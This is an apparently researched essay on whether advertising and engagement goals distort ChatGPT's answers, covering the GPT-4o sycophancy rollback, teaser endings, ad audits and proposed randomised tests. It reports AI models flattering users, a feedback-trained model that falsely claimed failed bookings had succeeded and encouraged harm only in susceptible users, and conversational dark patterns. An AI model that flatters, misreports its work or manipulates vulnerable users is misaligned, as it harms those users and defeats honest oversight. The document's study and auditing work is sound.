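These studies are a warning about Intelligent UI rather than evidence against it. In both, the models were designing pages for a shop, whereas ChatGPT is supposed to design its answers for the user. Models can treat sponsored products differently depending on whom they work for. The models in the studies are also several generations older than GPT-6. In addition, OpenAI's library of components limits what GPT-6 can put on the screen. If the library has no countdown timer, GPT-6 can't easily add one, but it can still decide which product to put first and what to leave out.

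If GPT-6 sometimes preselected a product because many shops do, this would benefit an operator that earns commissions. It would become a distortion if OpenAI noticed that preselection increased sales and kept it for that reason.

### When an interactive answer is better

For many purchases, an interactive answer should help people choose well. In *Consumer Decision Making in Online Shopping Environments* (2000), Häubl and Trifts gave some shoppers in a simulated online store a table that they could sort by any attribute. These shoppers seriously considered fewer but better products, and their final choices were also better on some of the measures. When models had a sponsor in their instructions, a user's request for a neutral table and the cheapest acceptable option removed almost all of the bias, though the table may not have been the reason.

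Controls can also expose a bad deal. With a slider for years of use, the purifier shopper could see that Alder is cheapest for the first nine months and Birch after that. In a text answer, the assistant has to guess how long the shopper will keep the purifier. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT can now give you interactive answers* similarly says that with ordinary replies, people have to work out which parts apply to them and then ask another question.

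Google researchers reported in *Generative UI* (2025) that raters strongly preferred pages built by the model over the model's usual formatted text when they ignored generation time. But raters also preferred ads that were hard to notice, so their preferences are a poor guide to whether a layout helps people decide. A better test would give shoppers a budget and a clear set of needs, show half of them text and half a generated interface, and count how many in each group chose the best product.

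### How to check a generated layout

Most existing tests of sponsored recommendations would miss a slanted layout because a person or another model reads only the text of the reply. A grader who saw only the words of the purifier replies could give the table and the cards the same score.

Researchers would need to record the screen. They could give a model three equally good products, randomly label one as sponsored, and note which product came first, which had the largest card and whether any was already selected. Without bias, the sponsored product would come first a third of the time. About 180 trials would give them an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in that rate from 33 to 43 per cent.

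Testing ChatGPT itself is harder, because outside researchers can't choose its sponsors at random. They could check whether ChatGPT puts a company first more often after it starts advertising. But a company may start advertising when it launches a better product, so researchers would also need to follow similar companies that didn't advertise.

A ban on preselected products in shopping answers would be much easier to enforce, because a single screenshot could prove a violation and nobody would have to work out what the assistant would have shown without the commission. The EU's Consumer Rights Directive already prevents shops from using a pre-ticked box to get a customer's consent to extra payments, such as insurance. Because that rule covers only extras, it would stop an assistant from adding a $20 warranty by default but probably wouldn't stop it from preselecting the Cedar.

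## Do engagement goals change what assistants say?

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days. The ratings served as an engagement goal, which is a target or training signal based on how much, how often or how contentedly people use a product. ChatGPT had no ads at the time, so an operator can have such a goal without advertisers, but ads make extra use more valuable.

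### What extra use is worth

Suppose 500 million people use the ad-supported version of an assistant, and each sends 20 messages a week, for a total of 10 billion. If the assistant shows one ad for every ten messages, it shows a billion ads a week. At $20 per thousand ads, the operator earns $20 million a week, or about $1 billion a year.

The number of messages is realistic. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, which works out to about 25 per person per week. The number of ads per message is a guess.

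Suppose the assistant starts ending its replies with a question, and people send 10 per cent more messages as a result. If nothing else changes, including the assistant's recommendations, the operator earns another $100 million a year.

Extra messages also cost money to answer. In this example, the average message brings in 0.2 cents, so the habit is profitable only if a reply costs less than that. Cheaper computing strengthens the incentive, and so does a closing question that leads towards shopping. Most ChatGPT advertisers now pay for clicks or bid for purchases, and a longer aimless chat produces few of either.

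Subscriptions reward engagement too. If 5 per cent of subscribers cancel each month, the average one stays for 20 months and pays $400 at $20 a month. If only 4 per cent cancel, the average rises to 25 months and $500. An operator therefore gains a lot from making subscribers reluctant to leave, but nothing from extra messages sent by people who would have stayed anyway.

OpenAI missed its target of a billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025 and still had a problem with subscribers leaving, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

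### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in early 2025, and OpenAI regularly updated its personality and abilities. The update it finished releasing on 25 April combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

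A model in training usually gets a score that combines several signals, such as whether a reply is correct, safe and helpful. Adding a signal makes the existing ones count for less. In an invented example, a candid reply scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If user ratings have a weight of *w* and the main signal has a weight of 1 − *w*, the candid reply scores 8 − 3*w* and the flattering one 6 + 3*w*, so the flattering reply wins once *w* is above one third. OpenAI believes that something similar happened when its combined changes weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) in check.

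As well as complimenting users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. When one user asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model looked good, and so did an A/B test in which a small share of users tried the new version. Some expert testers who chatted with the model said it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether a model was ready for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because the users in the A/B test liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call".

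By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI also added tests for sycophancy to its model approval process, said it would sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when the A/B results were good. The last change matters most here because testers had noticed the problem and the company had overruled them.

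### The usage figures behind the decision

OpenAI's account leaves unclear how much its managers cared about users coming back. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. By April 2025, the share of people who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure inside the company. Four employees said that users in the A/B test preferred the new version's replies and were more likely to return daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that the new version was too eager to keep conversations going.

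The rollback didn't remove the problem entirely. OpenAI went back to a version from March, which was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman had said were too sycophantic.

Another kind of user feedback had shaped GPT-4o from the start. According to a Wall Street Journal report reposted by Low (2025) in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, OpenAI trained the model on side-by-side comparisons that ChatGPT showed users millions of times a day. Early versions with a lot of this training barely improved on tests of science and reasoning, but people liked them far more than expected. One person who worked on the model called the increase in daily users "a 'wow' bump". Some staff had warned that relying too heavily on this feedback could make the model unsafe.

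Later events show why a company might hesitate to give up such a bump. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less agreeable. Many users complained that it was cold, and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October, Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told staff that the new version wasn't connecting with users and shared a memo with a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. In December, Altman called for "better use of user signals" in a "code red" memo.

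OpenAI replies that it wants "healthy engagement", and that people returning to ChatGPT shows it is useful. It also says it has changed its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence, and that it balances this feedback with expert review and safety testing.

The possible harms are much more serious than bad business advice. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases can't show how often ChatGPT caused a crisis, and OpenAI says it is still unclear how large a role AI plays.

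### Was this distortion?

In the GPT-4o case, user feedback made a deployed assistant's answers worse. That alone doesn't make it distortion, because a charity with no income might also have trained its assistant on thumbs-up ratings and made the same mistake.

The decision to release the update is better evidence of commercial influence than the training signal is. OpenAI had good usage figures and a warning from its own testers, and it gave more weight to the figures. A company with less need to grow might have waited. But managers who sincerely believed that users were the best judges of ChatGPT would have made the same choice, and OpenAI has published nothing that rules this out.

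Advertising didn't directly cause the problem, since ChatGPT didn't show ads until more than nine months later. Critics who cite GPT-4o as a warning about ads are therefore also assuming that ad revenue makes a company more willing to trust its usage figures over its testers. The arithmetic above makes this plausible, but the GPT-4o case doesn't test it.

Going without ads doesn't prevent sycophancy either. Willison's *7 posts tagged “sycophancy”* quotes figures from Anthropic, whose assistant Claude has no ads. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9 per cent of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. The rate was 25 per cent for conversations about relationships and 38 per cent for those about spirituality.

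### Teaser endings in March 2026

In the clearest case since ads arrived, ChatGPT ended replies by mentioning something interesting but withholding the details. Reddit users compared examples on 7 March 2026, about four weeks after the first ads. MediaCat UK's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* describes an answer about a shaggy haircut called a wolf cut, which ended by mentioning "one very specific mistake stylists make" that could ruin the cut, without saying what the mistake was.

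Hinting at a mistake without naming it is worse for the user than an ordinary follow-up question, because the user has to send another message to learn what the assistant could have said in the same sentence. In a product with ads, that message may also create another place to show an ad.

ChatGPT was already prompting users to keep chatting before it showed ads, although the timing looks suspicious. Newser's *Chatbots Are Trapping Us With Endless Engagement Prompts* (2025) reports that in September 2025, Lila Shroff of the Atlantic found that ChatGPT kept offering headache cures, each supposedly quicker than the last.

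An outside test suggests that the March teasers came from ChatGPT's system prompt rather than its training. *Engagement bait is probably a system prompt phenomenon* tested GPT-5 models without a system prompt by asking "How can I rake my yard?" 450 times. The question often produced teasers on ChatGPT's website, but none of the 450 replies contained one, so the true rate without a system prompt was probably below 1 per cent. Another 864 runs with other questions, across eight models from three companies, also produced none. On the website, the teasers seemed to start in several models at once. The author could still get one there on 16 March but not on 17 March.

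The author was about to start a job at an AI lab, but anyone with access to the models could have repeated the test. A larger uncertainty is that the models on the website may have differed from the ones tested. Training could also have played a part, because it determines how a model interprets an instruction. A harmless line such as "suggest a useful next step" could produce teasers if the model had learned that people respond to them.

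OpenAI responded to the complaints with an update. It would reduce phrases such as "you'll never believe", according to release notes described by the news aggregator Particle.news in March 2026. Some users said they had already stopped using ChatGPT because of the teasers. As with GPT-4o, OpenAI fixed a habit that annoyed users enough to complain. Nobody outside the company knows what the instruction was, or whether anyone had tested its effect on the number of messages.

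### Training on approval

Experiments can show what happens when a developer trains a model on approval and does little to restrain it. In an early example, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, on ratings from simulated users. It worked like this:

1. The model replied to simulated users, who wanted things like help with a booking or support for a bad habit.
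2. Another language model, playing the user, rated each conversation from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. They trained the model to produce more replies like the first group and fewer like the second, then repeated the process.

The model behaved well at first in nearly all of these situations, but it learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. In the booking task, the software always failed and users gave bad ratings when told. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk people out of the trip. It also learned to encourage users who wanted support for drug use or violence.

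In the most worrying version, only 2 per cent of users rewarded the model for harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged only them, since encouraging everyone would have lost the approval of the other 98 per cent. For an assistant with 500 million users, 2 per cent would be 10 million people.

GPT-4o flattered people who disliked flattery, and they complained. A model that flattered only people who enjoyed it could have done well in the same A/B test and drawn far fewer complaints. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity might not have detected the problem, because the model trained on a group of users in which 2 per cent were susceptible scored about the same on them as the original model.

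Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the problem. Adding ordinary safety training data had little effect, even when it made up three quarters of the total. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some tasks. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the lies, but the trained model talked people out of booking instead.

The setup made manipulation easier to learn than it would be in a real product, because the software failed every time and susceptible users were often explicitly described as easily led. The researchers got similar results without that clue, though. The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce a model that targets vulnerable people, but not that any company's assistant does so.

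El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over an audience. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts, with instructions to stay truthful. Twenty simulated people chose between two versions of each text, and the researchers trained the model on the winner. In the variant shown here, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked the texts for problems:

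| Share of texts with the problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

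After training, the share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. This 188.6 per cent increase is the paper's most striking figure. The trained model's posts won 57.5 per cent of comparisons with the untrained model's. Llama's posts also became more popular with training, but they contained less disinformation than before.

Most of the other changes are small. Assuming each model wrote one pitch for each of the 1,024 test products, Qwen's misleading pitches increased from about 9 to 13, which could easily be chance. The summary also pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deception, but these come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3 per cent, the larger of the two gains, raised deception by only 5.7 per cent.

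*Moloch's Bargain* is therefore good evidence that training for popularity can increase falsehoods, but weaker evidence that it usually does. One result also held for real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.

### Dark patterns in conversation

Models can put dark patterns into the web pages they build, but they can also steer people in ordinary conversation, for example through flattery, false friendship or needlessly long replies.

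*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with 660 prompts designed to bring out six kinds of bad behaviour. Three of the 14 (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) also judged the replies. Two of the six kinds are closely related to the operator's income. "User retention" means the model tries to create a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what it is. "Brand bias" means it favours its developer's own products, for example when a user asks it to rank chatbots.

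| Model | User retention | Brand bias |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 97% | 26% |
| Mistral 7B | 93% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 63% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 83% | 31% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 22% |
| Average of all 14 models | 77% | 29% |

These rates don't measure how often users encounter this behaviour, because the prompts were meant to provoke it. All the models are now several generations old, and the researchers tested them without their operators' system prompts.

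The paper concludes that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products, but testing a model's replies can't show what its developer intended. A model may praise its maker because its training data contained such praise. The retention scores are even harder to attribute to a profit motive. Mistral 7B scored 93 per cent, yet it is free to download, so its developer earns nothing directly from longer chats. It may have learned from human conversations to talk like a friend. The large gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the others suggests that developers can reduce the behaviour.

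User ratings might discourage these tactics if people noticed and disliked them. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) showed 34 regular chatbot users pairs of replies to the same message, one with a dark pattern and one without, and asked whether either reply felt manipulative.

In one scenario, a user asked which colour of light would help them sleep, and the reply added a list of lamps with prices. Thirty-one of the 34 participants found this manipulative, and only one of those 31 preferred it to the neutral reply. But only 19 noticed a needlessly long reply to a coding question, and 17 noticed excessive flattery, which some participants took for ordinary politeness.

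All the participants were under 30, and each tactic appeared in only one scenario, so another example of flattery might have given a different result. People probably notice less in everyday use, where nobody shows them a neutral version or asks about manipulation. Still, the difference between 31 and 17 is large, which suggests that user ratings would discourage blatant selling much more than flattery or padded replies.

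### Checking the promise about time spent

OpenAI could keep its promise not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and still set a target for daily users or train its models on thumbs-up ratings.

Before ChatGPT had ads, OpenAI said its real test was whether people returned and felt they were making progress, The Decoder reported. OpenAI also planned to remind people to take breaks during long sessions. But people were more likely to return to the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, so it met the first criterion. It may have met the second too, because someone whose bad business idea it praised could easily feel they were making progress.

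Heavy use isn't a reliable sign of benefit either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people for a month, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that ChatGPT harmed them, since lonely people may use it more.

OpenAI's own records could show whether it keeps the promise:

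- **Training signals.** Which signals did each model's training use, how much weight did each one have, and did any of them reflect time, visits or messages?
- **Release decisions.** Which figures did managers see for each A/B test, and how often did they reject a version that increased use?
- **Staff targets.** Does anyone's bonus depend on how much people use ChatGPT?

The most useful figure might be the number of messages people need to finish a task. If one version of ChatGPT takes four messages to produce a good complaint letter and another takes six, the second increases use by half without helping anyone more. OpenAI could also ask people a month later whether the advice had worked out. That would fit its promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and flattery would be less likely to raise the score.

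Outsiders can test part of this by asking the same questions on ChatGPT's free and paid plans and counting the replies that end with a teaser or an offer. If the rate were 10 per cent on one plan and 12 per cent on the other, they would need about 3,800 replies from each plan to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. This comparison could reveal special instructions for the plans with ads. To catch a change that affected every plan, researchers would have to repeat the questions every week and look for sudden shifts, much as replies to the question about raking a yard showed when the teasers stopped.

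## Have answers in real products changed because of commercial pressure?

No published study shows that advertising has changed ChatGPT's answers. Outsiders have collected hundreds of thousands of its ads since February and measured who sees them and how often the answer above an ad names the advertiser. But nobody appears to have published the most direct test, asking ChatGPT the same questions with ads on and off.

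The best evidence of commercial pressure affecting answers is still the flattering GPT-4o update, which came before ChatGPT had ads.

### Who sees ChatGPT's ads

Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa published *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads* on 5 August 2026. Friedler and colleagues presented the analysis to a wider audience in a Brookings article in October.

Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes a sock-puppet audit, in which researchers created 91 accounts for imaginary people and recorded what ChatGPT showed each one. The accounts represented different income and racial groups, based on the demographics of real neighbourhoods. Using 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations, the researchers collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, or about one ad for every 35 conversations.

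Accounts with lower incomes were more likely to get ads. Each extra $1,000 of median household income cut the odds of an ad by about 2 per cent, so a difference of $50,000 would cut them to about 36 per cent of their original level (0.98⁵⁰). The published figure of 0.98 is rounded, so the true result could be anywhere from 28 to 47 per cent. The researchers found no significant effect of race, but their sample was too small to rule one out.

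The researchers couldn't tell why income mattered. Advertisers may have targeted certain users, or the simulated accounts may have had different conversations. The result doesn't show that OpenAI targets poorer people. But if ads did distort answers, poorer users would probably be affected more often, especially since people on the more expensive plans see no ads.

Most of the ads were for consumer goods, and retailers and information companies together placed about 57 per cent of all the ads. The ads usually promoted a company rather than a particular product, and were clearly separate from the text of the answer. This separation supports the visible part of OpenAI's promise, but the findings cover only the ads, not the advice above them.

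### Do answers name the company in the ad?

*ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* (Deda, 2026) reports a study that examined ChatGPT's answers. On 23 July, SE Ranking, which sells software for tracking brands in search engines and AI answers, ran 50,006 commercial prompts through ChatGPT in the US. It saved each answer, its sources and any ad, then compared the results with an earlier run of the same prompts in Google's AI Mode.

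| | ChatGPT | Google's AI Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with an ad | 25.94% | 29.45% |
| Advertiser's website among the answer's sources | 3.63% | 11.53% |
| Exact page from the ad among the sources | 0.09% | 1.95% |
| Healthcare prompts with an ad | 28.69% | 2.64% |
| News and politics prompts with an ad | 28.76% | 6.8% |

ChatGPT named the advertiser in about 576 of the 12,974 answers that came with an ad, or 4.44 per cent. If OpenAI was writing sponsors' names into the answers above their ads, it did so in no more than that share of answers.

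The true figure could be zero or close to 4.44 per cent, because Deda doesn't report how often ChatGPT would have named the same companies without ads. If that rate were 2 per cent, ads more than doubled it, but if it were 6 per cent, ads reduced it.

Some of these advertisers would rarely appear in an answer anyway. BestMoney, which placed at least 13.56 per cent of the ads, is a comparison site, and someone who asks for a good insurer expects the names of insurers. About one ad in seven was no closer to the question than a randomly chosen ad. For instance, someone who asked about dating apps for serious relationships got an ad for the clothing and homeware shop Quince.

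The 4.44 per cent limit applies only to companies named above their own ads. It doesn't cover other ways an assistant could help a sponsor, such as leaving out the sponsor's main rival or recommending the sponsor in a chat that carried another company's ad. Google's advertisers may be better known or have more useful websites, so its higher rates aren't evidence of favouritism.

Two smaller checks support the same conclusion. Floodlight (2026), an advertising company, ran 550 queries and found that the ad under a recommended brand usually came from a different company. Adblock Plus' *Ads inside AI* (2026) reports that the answer sometimes recommends a competitor of the company in the ad, so the assistant isn't obviously working for the advertiser. However, all three companies have products to sell. SE Ranking and Floodlight both tell businesses that appearing in ChatGPT's answers and buying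 its ads are separate jobs, a claim that benefits them because they help with such jobs.

In February, OpenAI also promised that ads would not appear near topics such as health or politics, but Deda found them under more than a quarter of the prompts in both categories. This doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise, because many of the news prompts were about newspaper subscriptions, and a healthcare prompt need not involve anybody's illness. OpenAI's ad policy, as quoted by Snyder, excludes "mental and personal health conversations", which would allow ads under questions about health products. But Google showed ads less than a tenth as often on the same healthcare prompts.

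### Ads in the same stream as the answer

In April 2026, a technical analysis worked out how ChatGPT delivers its ads by examining the data that reaches the user's browser. As AI Beat summarises it, the process works like this:

1. OpenAI's server sends the answer to the browser a few words at a time, in one continuous stream. Ads arrive in the same stream as separate blocks of data, in among the pieces of text.
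2. The browser loads the ad's pictures from OpenAI's own servers, which lets OpenAI record every view.
3. When the user clicks, the link carries an encrypted code to the advertiser's website. (Engineers call this code a token, but it has nothing to do with the pieces of text that models process.)
4. An OpenAI program on that website saves the code in the user's browser for 720 hours, or 30 days.
5. If the user then buys something, the program can report the purchase to OpenAI along with the code, so that OpenAI can match the sale to the ad.

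The first step doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim that its ads are separate from its answers. The stream contains only what leaves OpenAI's servers, while whether the answers are independent of the ads depends on what the model receives before it writes. A server can take text from one program and ads from another and send both over the same connection. Separate streams wouldn't have proved the claim either, because the model could still have received the ads beforehand.

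By contrast, a model does read the ads that arrive through the outside tools Pouryousef and colleagues studied.

Researchers could look for the same thing in ChatGPT by buying an ad for a real kettle and giving it an odd nickname that appears only in the ad. They could then continue conversations where the ad had appeared. If ChatGPT used the nickname without the user mentioning it or asking about the ad, the ad's text must have reached the model. If the nickname never came up, that would be weaker evidence that the text hadn't reached the model, because a model can receive text without repeating it.

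The last step in the list may matter more for distortion than the first. OpenAI has records of the conversation, the ad and, when the advertiser reports it, the purchase. According to AI Beat, nobody else can see all three. OpenAI could use this data to learn which kinds of answers lead to sales. There is no evidence that it has trained a model on the data, and doing so would break its promise.

Outsiders have generally had more success tracking where chat data goes than finding out what shapes the answers. In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan and Vekaria (2026) examined 20 popular chatbots and found that 17 shared information with at least one other company. Three sent readable pieces of the conversation to Microsoft Clarity, a service that records how visitors use a website. These are serious privacy findings, but a chatbot that sends conversations to an analytics company may still give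 impartial advice.

### The Target suggestion

Users said ChatGPT was showing ads two months before it officially had any. On 3 December 2025, Benjamin De Kraker, who paid for ChatGPT Plus, posted a screenshot from a chat about BitLocker, Windows' disk-encryption tool. The screenshot included an invitation to shop at Target, the US retail chain.

Gizmodo concluded that the Target link wasn't technically an ad, though it found such links "extremely ad-like". A few weeks earlier, Target had announced a feature that would connect ChatGPT users to its online store. OpenAI staff replied that the link was only a suggestion to use Target's app and had no financial component. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, still accepted that the company had fallen short and said it had turned such suggestions off.

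If OpenAI's account is right, nobody had paid for the suggestion. But an operator can gain from promoting a partner without charging for each suggestion, for example because it wants shops to build apps for its product. A link to a department store doesn't help someone trying to encrypt a hard drive. If it appeared because the software misjudged what the user wanted, it was an ordinary mistake. If it appeared because OpenAI accepted poor suggestions to get people to try its partners' apps, its commercial interests distorted the answer slightly. OpenAI hasn't published anything that shows which happened.

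### Which shop comes first

ChatGPT's ranking of shops is a clearer example of a link between revenue and recommendations. In September 2025, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy from some shops without leaving ChatGPT. The shop paid OpenAI a fee for each sale. OpenAI said the fees didn't influence which products ChatGPT showed. But when several shops sold the same product, ChatGPT ranked them partly by whether they offered Instant Checkout, along with price, availability and other factors.

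This closely resembles the example of the $60 and $80 shoes. OpenAI said the reason was a better experience for users, and an easier purchase is worth something to them. If someone would pay $1 to avoid filling in a form, an assistant could reasonably put a shop with Instant Checkout above one that charges 50 cents less, but putting it above one that charges $20 less would be hard to defend. OpenAI didn't say how much weight it gave Instant Checkout, so the rule could have been harmless or could have cost users quite a lot.

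To detect this kind of bias, researchers would have to record each shop's full price, delivery time and returns policy, then check whether shops that paid OpenAI a fee ranked above shops with better offers. Counting how often answers name advertisers wouldn't reveal it, because both shops sell the same shoes.

An operator can also gain if its assistant recommends the operator's products. The *DarkBench* tests found this bias in some models, but they don't show what ChatGPT users saw.

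### Did ChatGPT change before its ads arrived?

The marketing agency Seer Interactive argues that OpenAI changed ChatGPT's answers 46 days before announcing its advertising plans, and calls the timing "The Smoking Gun". The agency analysed 206,412 responses about 43 brands. From 1 December 2025, the average number of sources per response rose from 5.7 to 10.4, and 55.8 per cent of the brands lost visibility.

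The figures are good evidence that ChatGPT changed, but not that advertising was the reason. Operators often update their models and search tools, and more sources could just as well be an improvement. OpenAI also halted its work on advertising that month. The brand figure of 55.8 per cent isn't striking either. It means that 24 of the 43 brands lost, and if each had been equally likely to gain or lose, 24 or more would have lost about 27 per cent of the time.

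A sudden increase in ads would be a better starting point for comparing answers. Writesonic (2026), which tracks ChatGPT's answers for its customers, saw the share of responses with an ad jump from 0.03 to 14.12 per cent on 26 May, and to 47.7 per cent in the US. OpenAI had hundreds of advertisers well before then, so the jump may partly reflect a change in which sessions could receive ads. The comparison would still be valid if researchers used the same kind of session before and after the jump.

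They would also need a group that didn't get ads, to account for other changes to ChatGPT. Britain, Brazil and Japan could have been that group, because OpenAI announced the launch of ads there only on 11 August. Suppose the share of US answers that recommended certain advertisers rose from 20 to 24 per cent after 26 May, while the share in Britain rose from 20 to 23 per cent. The best estimate of the ads' effect would then be the difference between the two increases, 1 percentage point. Even this would be uncertain, since OpenAI may release a new model in one country before another.

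### How to test answer independence

A randomised test would be more convincing. When the ads began, Abdullahi, in *The Ads Are Here*, reported that people on the Free plan could turn them off in exchange for fewer daily messages. If that option is still available, researchers could compare accounts on the same plan:

1. Choose shopping questions on topics that attract a lot of ads. List the companies that advertise there, along with some similar companies that don't.
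2. Create new accounts on the Free plan and turn ads off in a randomly chosen half of them.
3. Ask both groups the same questions at the same time, each in a new chat with memory switched off.
4. Save the full screen and the name of the model. Remove the ads before grading, so that the graders can't tell which group an answer came from.
5. Count the answers in each group that recommend a company on the list of advertisers, then do the same for the companies that don't advertise.

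If ads influence the answers, the group with ads should recommend the advertisers more often. A similar rise in recommendations of the other companies would suggest another cause, such as a general tendency to name more brands.

The number of answers each group needs is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₂* − *p₁*)²

where *p₁* and *p₂* are the shares of answers that recommend an advertiser with ads off and on. The 7.85 comes from accepting a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when ads have no effect, and wanting an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the chosen size. For a rise from 20 to 30 per cent, the sum is 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 290.

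| Ads off | Ads on | Answers needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | About 290 |
| 20% | 22% | About 6,500 |
| 20% | 21% | About 25,600 |

Halving the size of an effect roughly quadruples the number of answers needed to detect it. A test with 290 answers per group could detect blatant favouritism, but it would usually miss a change of one or two points, the size critics expect to see first.

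The choice of questions also matters, because not every answer carries an ad even when ads are switched on. Suppose ads raise the rate from 20 to 30 per cent, but only in answers that carry one. If a quarter of answers do, as in Deda's study, the overall rate rises to only about 22.6 per cent, and researchers need about 3,900 answers per group instead of 290. Evertune's *Some brands are way ahead in ChatGPT advertising* reports ads on 72 per cent of responses to prompts with phrases such as "where to buy" or "under $300". With questions like these, about 540 answers per group would be enough.

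Answers that discuss many brands may be more likely to attract an ad. If so, dropping the answers that didn't get one would make it look as if ads led to more brand mentions, when the mentions had attracted the ads.

Answers from the same account may also resemble one another, so they provide less information than the same number from separate accounts. With 20 answers per account and a correlation of 0.05 between them, researchers would need 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95, times as many answers. The 290 answers in each group would become about 570, from 29 accounts. The study would still be much smaller than *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, which covered 91 accounts and 127,000 conversations.

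### What could spoil the comparison

Comparing free accounts with paying ones would be easier, but subscribers may get a better model, which could explain any difference in the answers. Even two free accounts may differ if one reaches its message limit and the product switches it to another model. Researchers should therefore keep both groups well below the lower of their message limits.

ChatGPT also draws on the web and on what it remembers about the user. If one group asked about headphones on Monday and the other on Friday, a review published in between could change the second group's answers. Having both groups ask at the same time avoids most of this problem. OpenAI may also be testing new versions of ChatGPT on some accounts, so it is better to use dozens of accounts than two.

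Adblock Plus counted 25 million blocked ads on ChatGPT between 30 April and 17 August. But because ads arrive in the same stream as the answer, a blocker probably just hides ads that OpenAI's system has already chosen. If so, users with and without a blocker are both sent ads, and using a blocker is no substitute for turning ads off.

In other products, researchers would first have to decide what counts as part of the answer. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), Microsoft's Copilot introduces each ad with an "ad voice" that explains its connection to the conversation, and Google can place ads inside an AI Overview as well as above or below it. If graders counted Copilot's introduction as part of the answer, they would find that every ad changed the answer. Excluding the introduction is probably a fairer way to test the recommendations,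 but some users may mistake the introduction for advice.

Fake accounts also have limits. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) warns that outside auditors can see little of the system they are studying and struggle to build representative samples. A new account that asks only about kettles and mattresses is unusual, and this test wouldn't reveal whether ChatGPT treats people differently after months of personal conversations.

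The largest limitation is still that comparing the two groups cannot detect changes made in training, because both use the same model. If training had raised the share of answers that recommend advertisers from 15 to 20 per cent, the share would be 20 per cent in both groups, however large the sample.

Other comparisons would cover some of the gaps:

| Comparison | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
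|---|---|---|
| Free accounts with ads on and off | Ads or special instructions that reach the model only in accounts with ads | Anything that affects both groups |
| A company's results before and after it starts advertising, next to similar companies that don't advertise | Favouritism towards that company on any plan | A general push towards shopping |
| Shops that do and don't pay the operator, for the same product | Slanted rankings of shops | Bias in the choice of product |
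| ChatGPT and the same model without a system prompt | The effect of OpenAI's instructions and other features of the product | Bias from training |

### What remains untested

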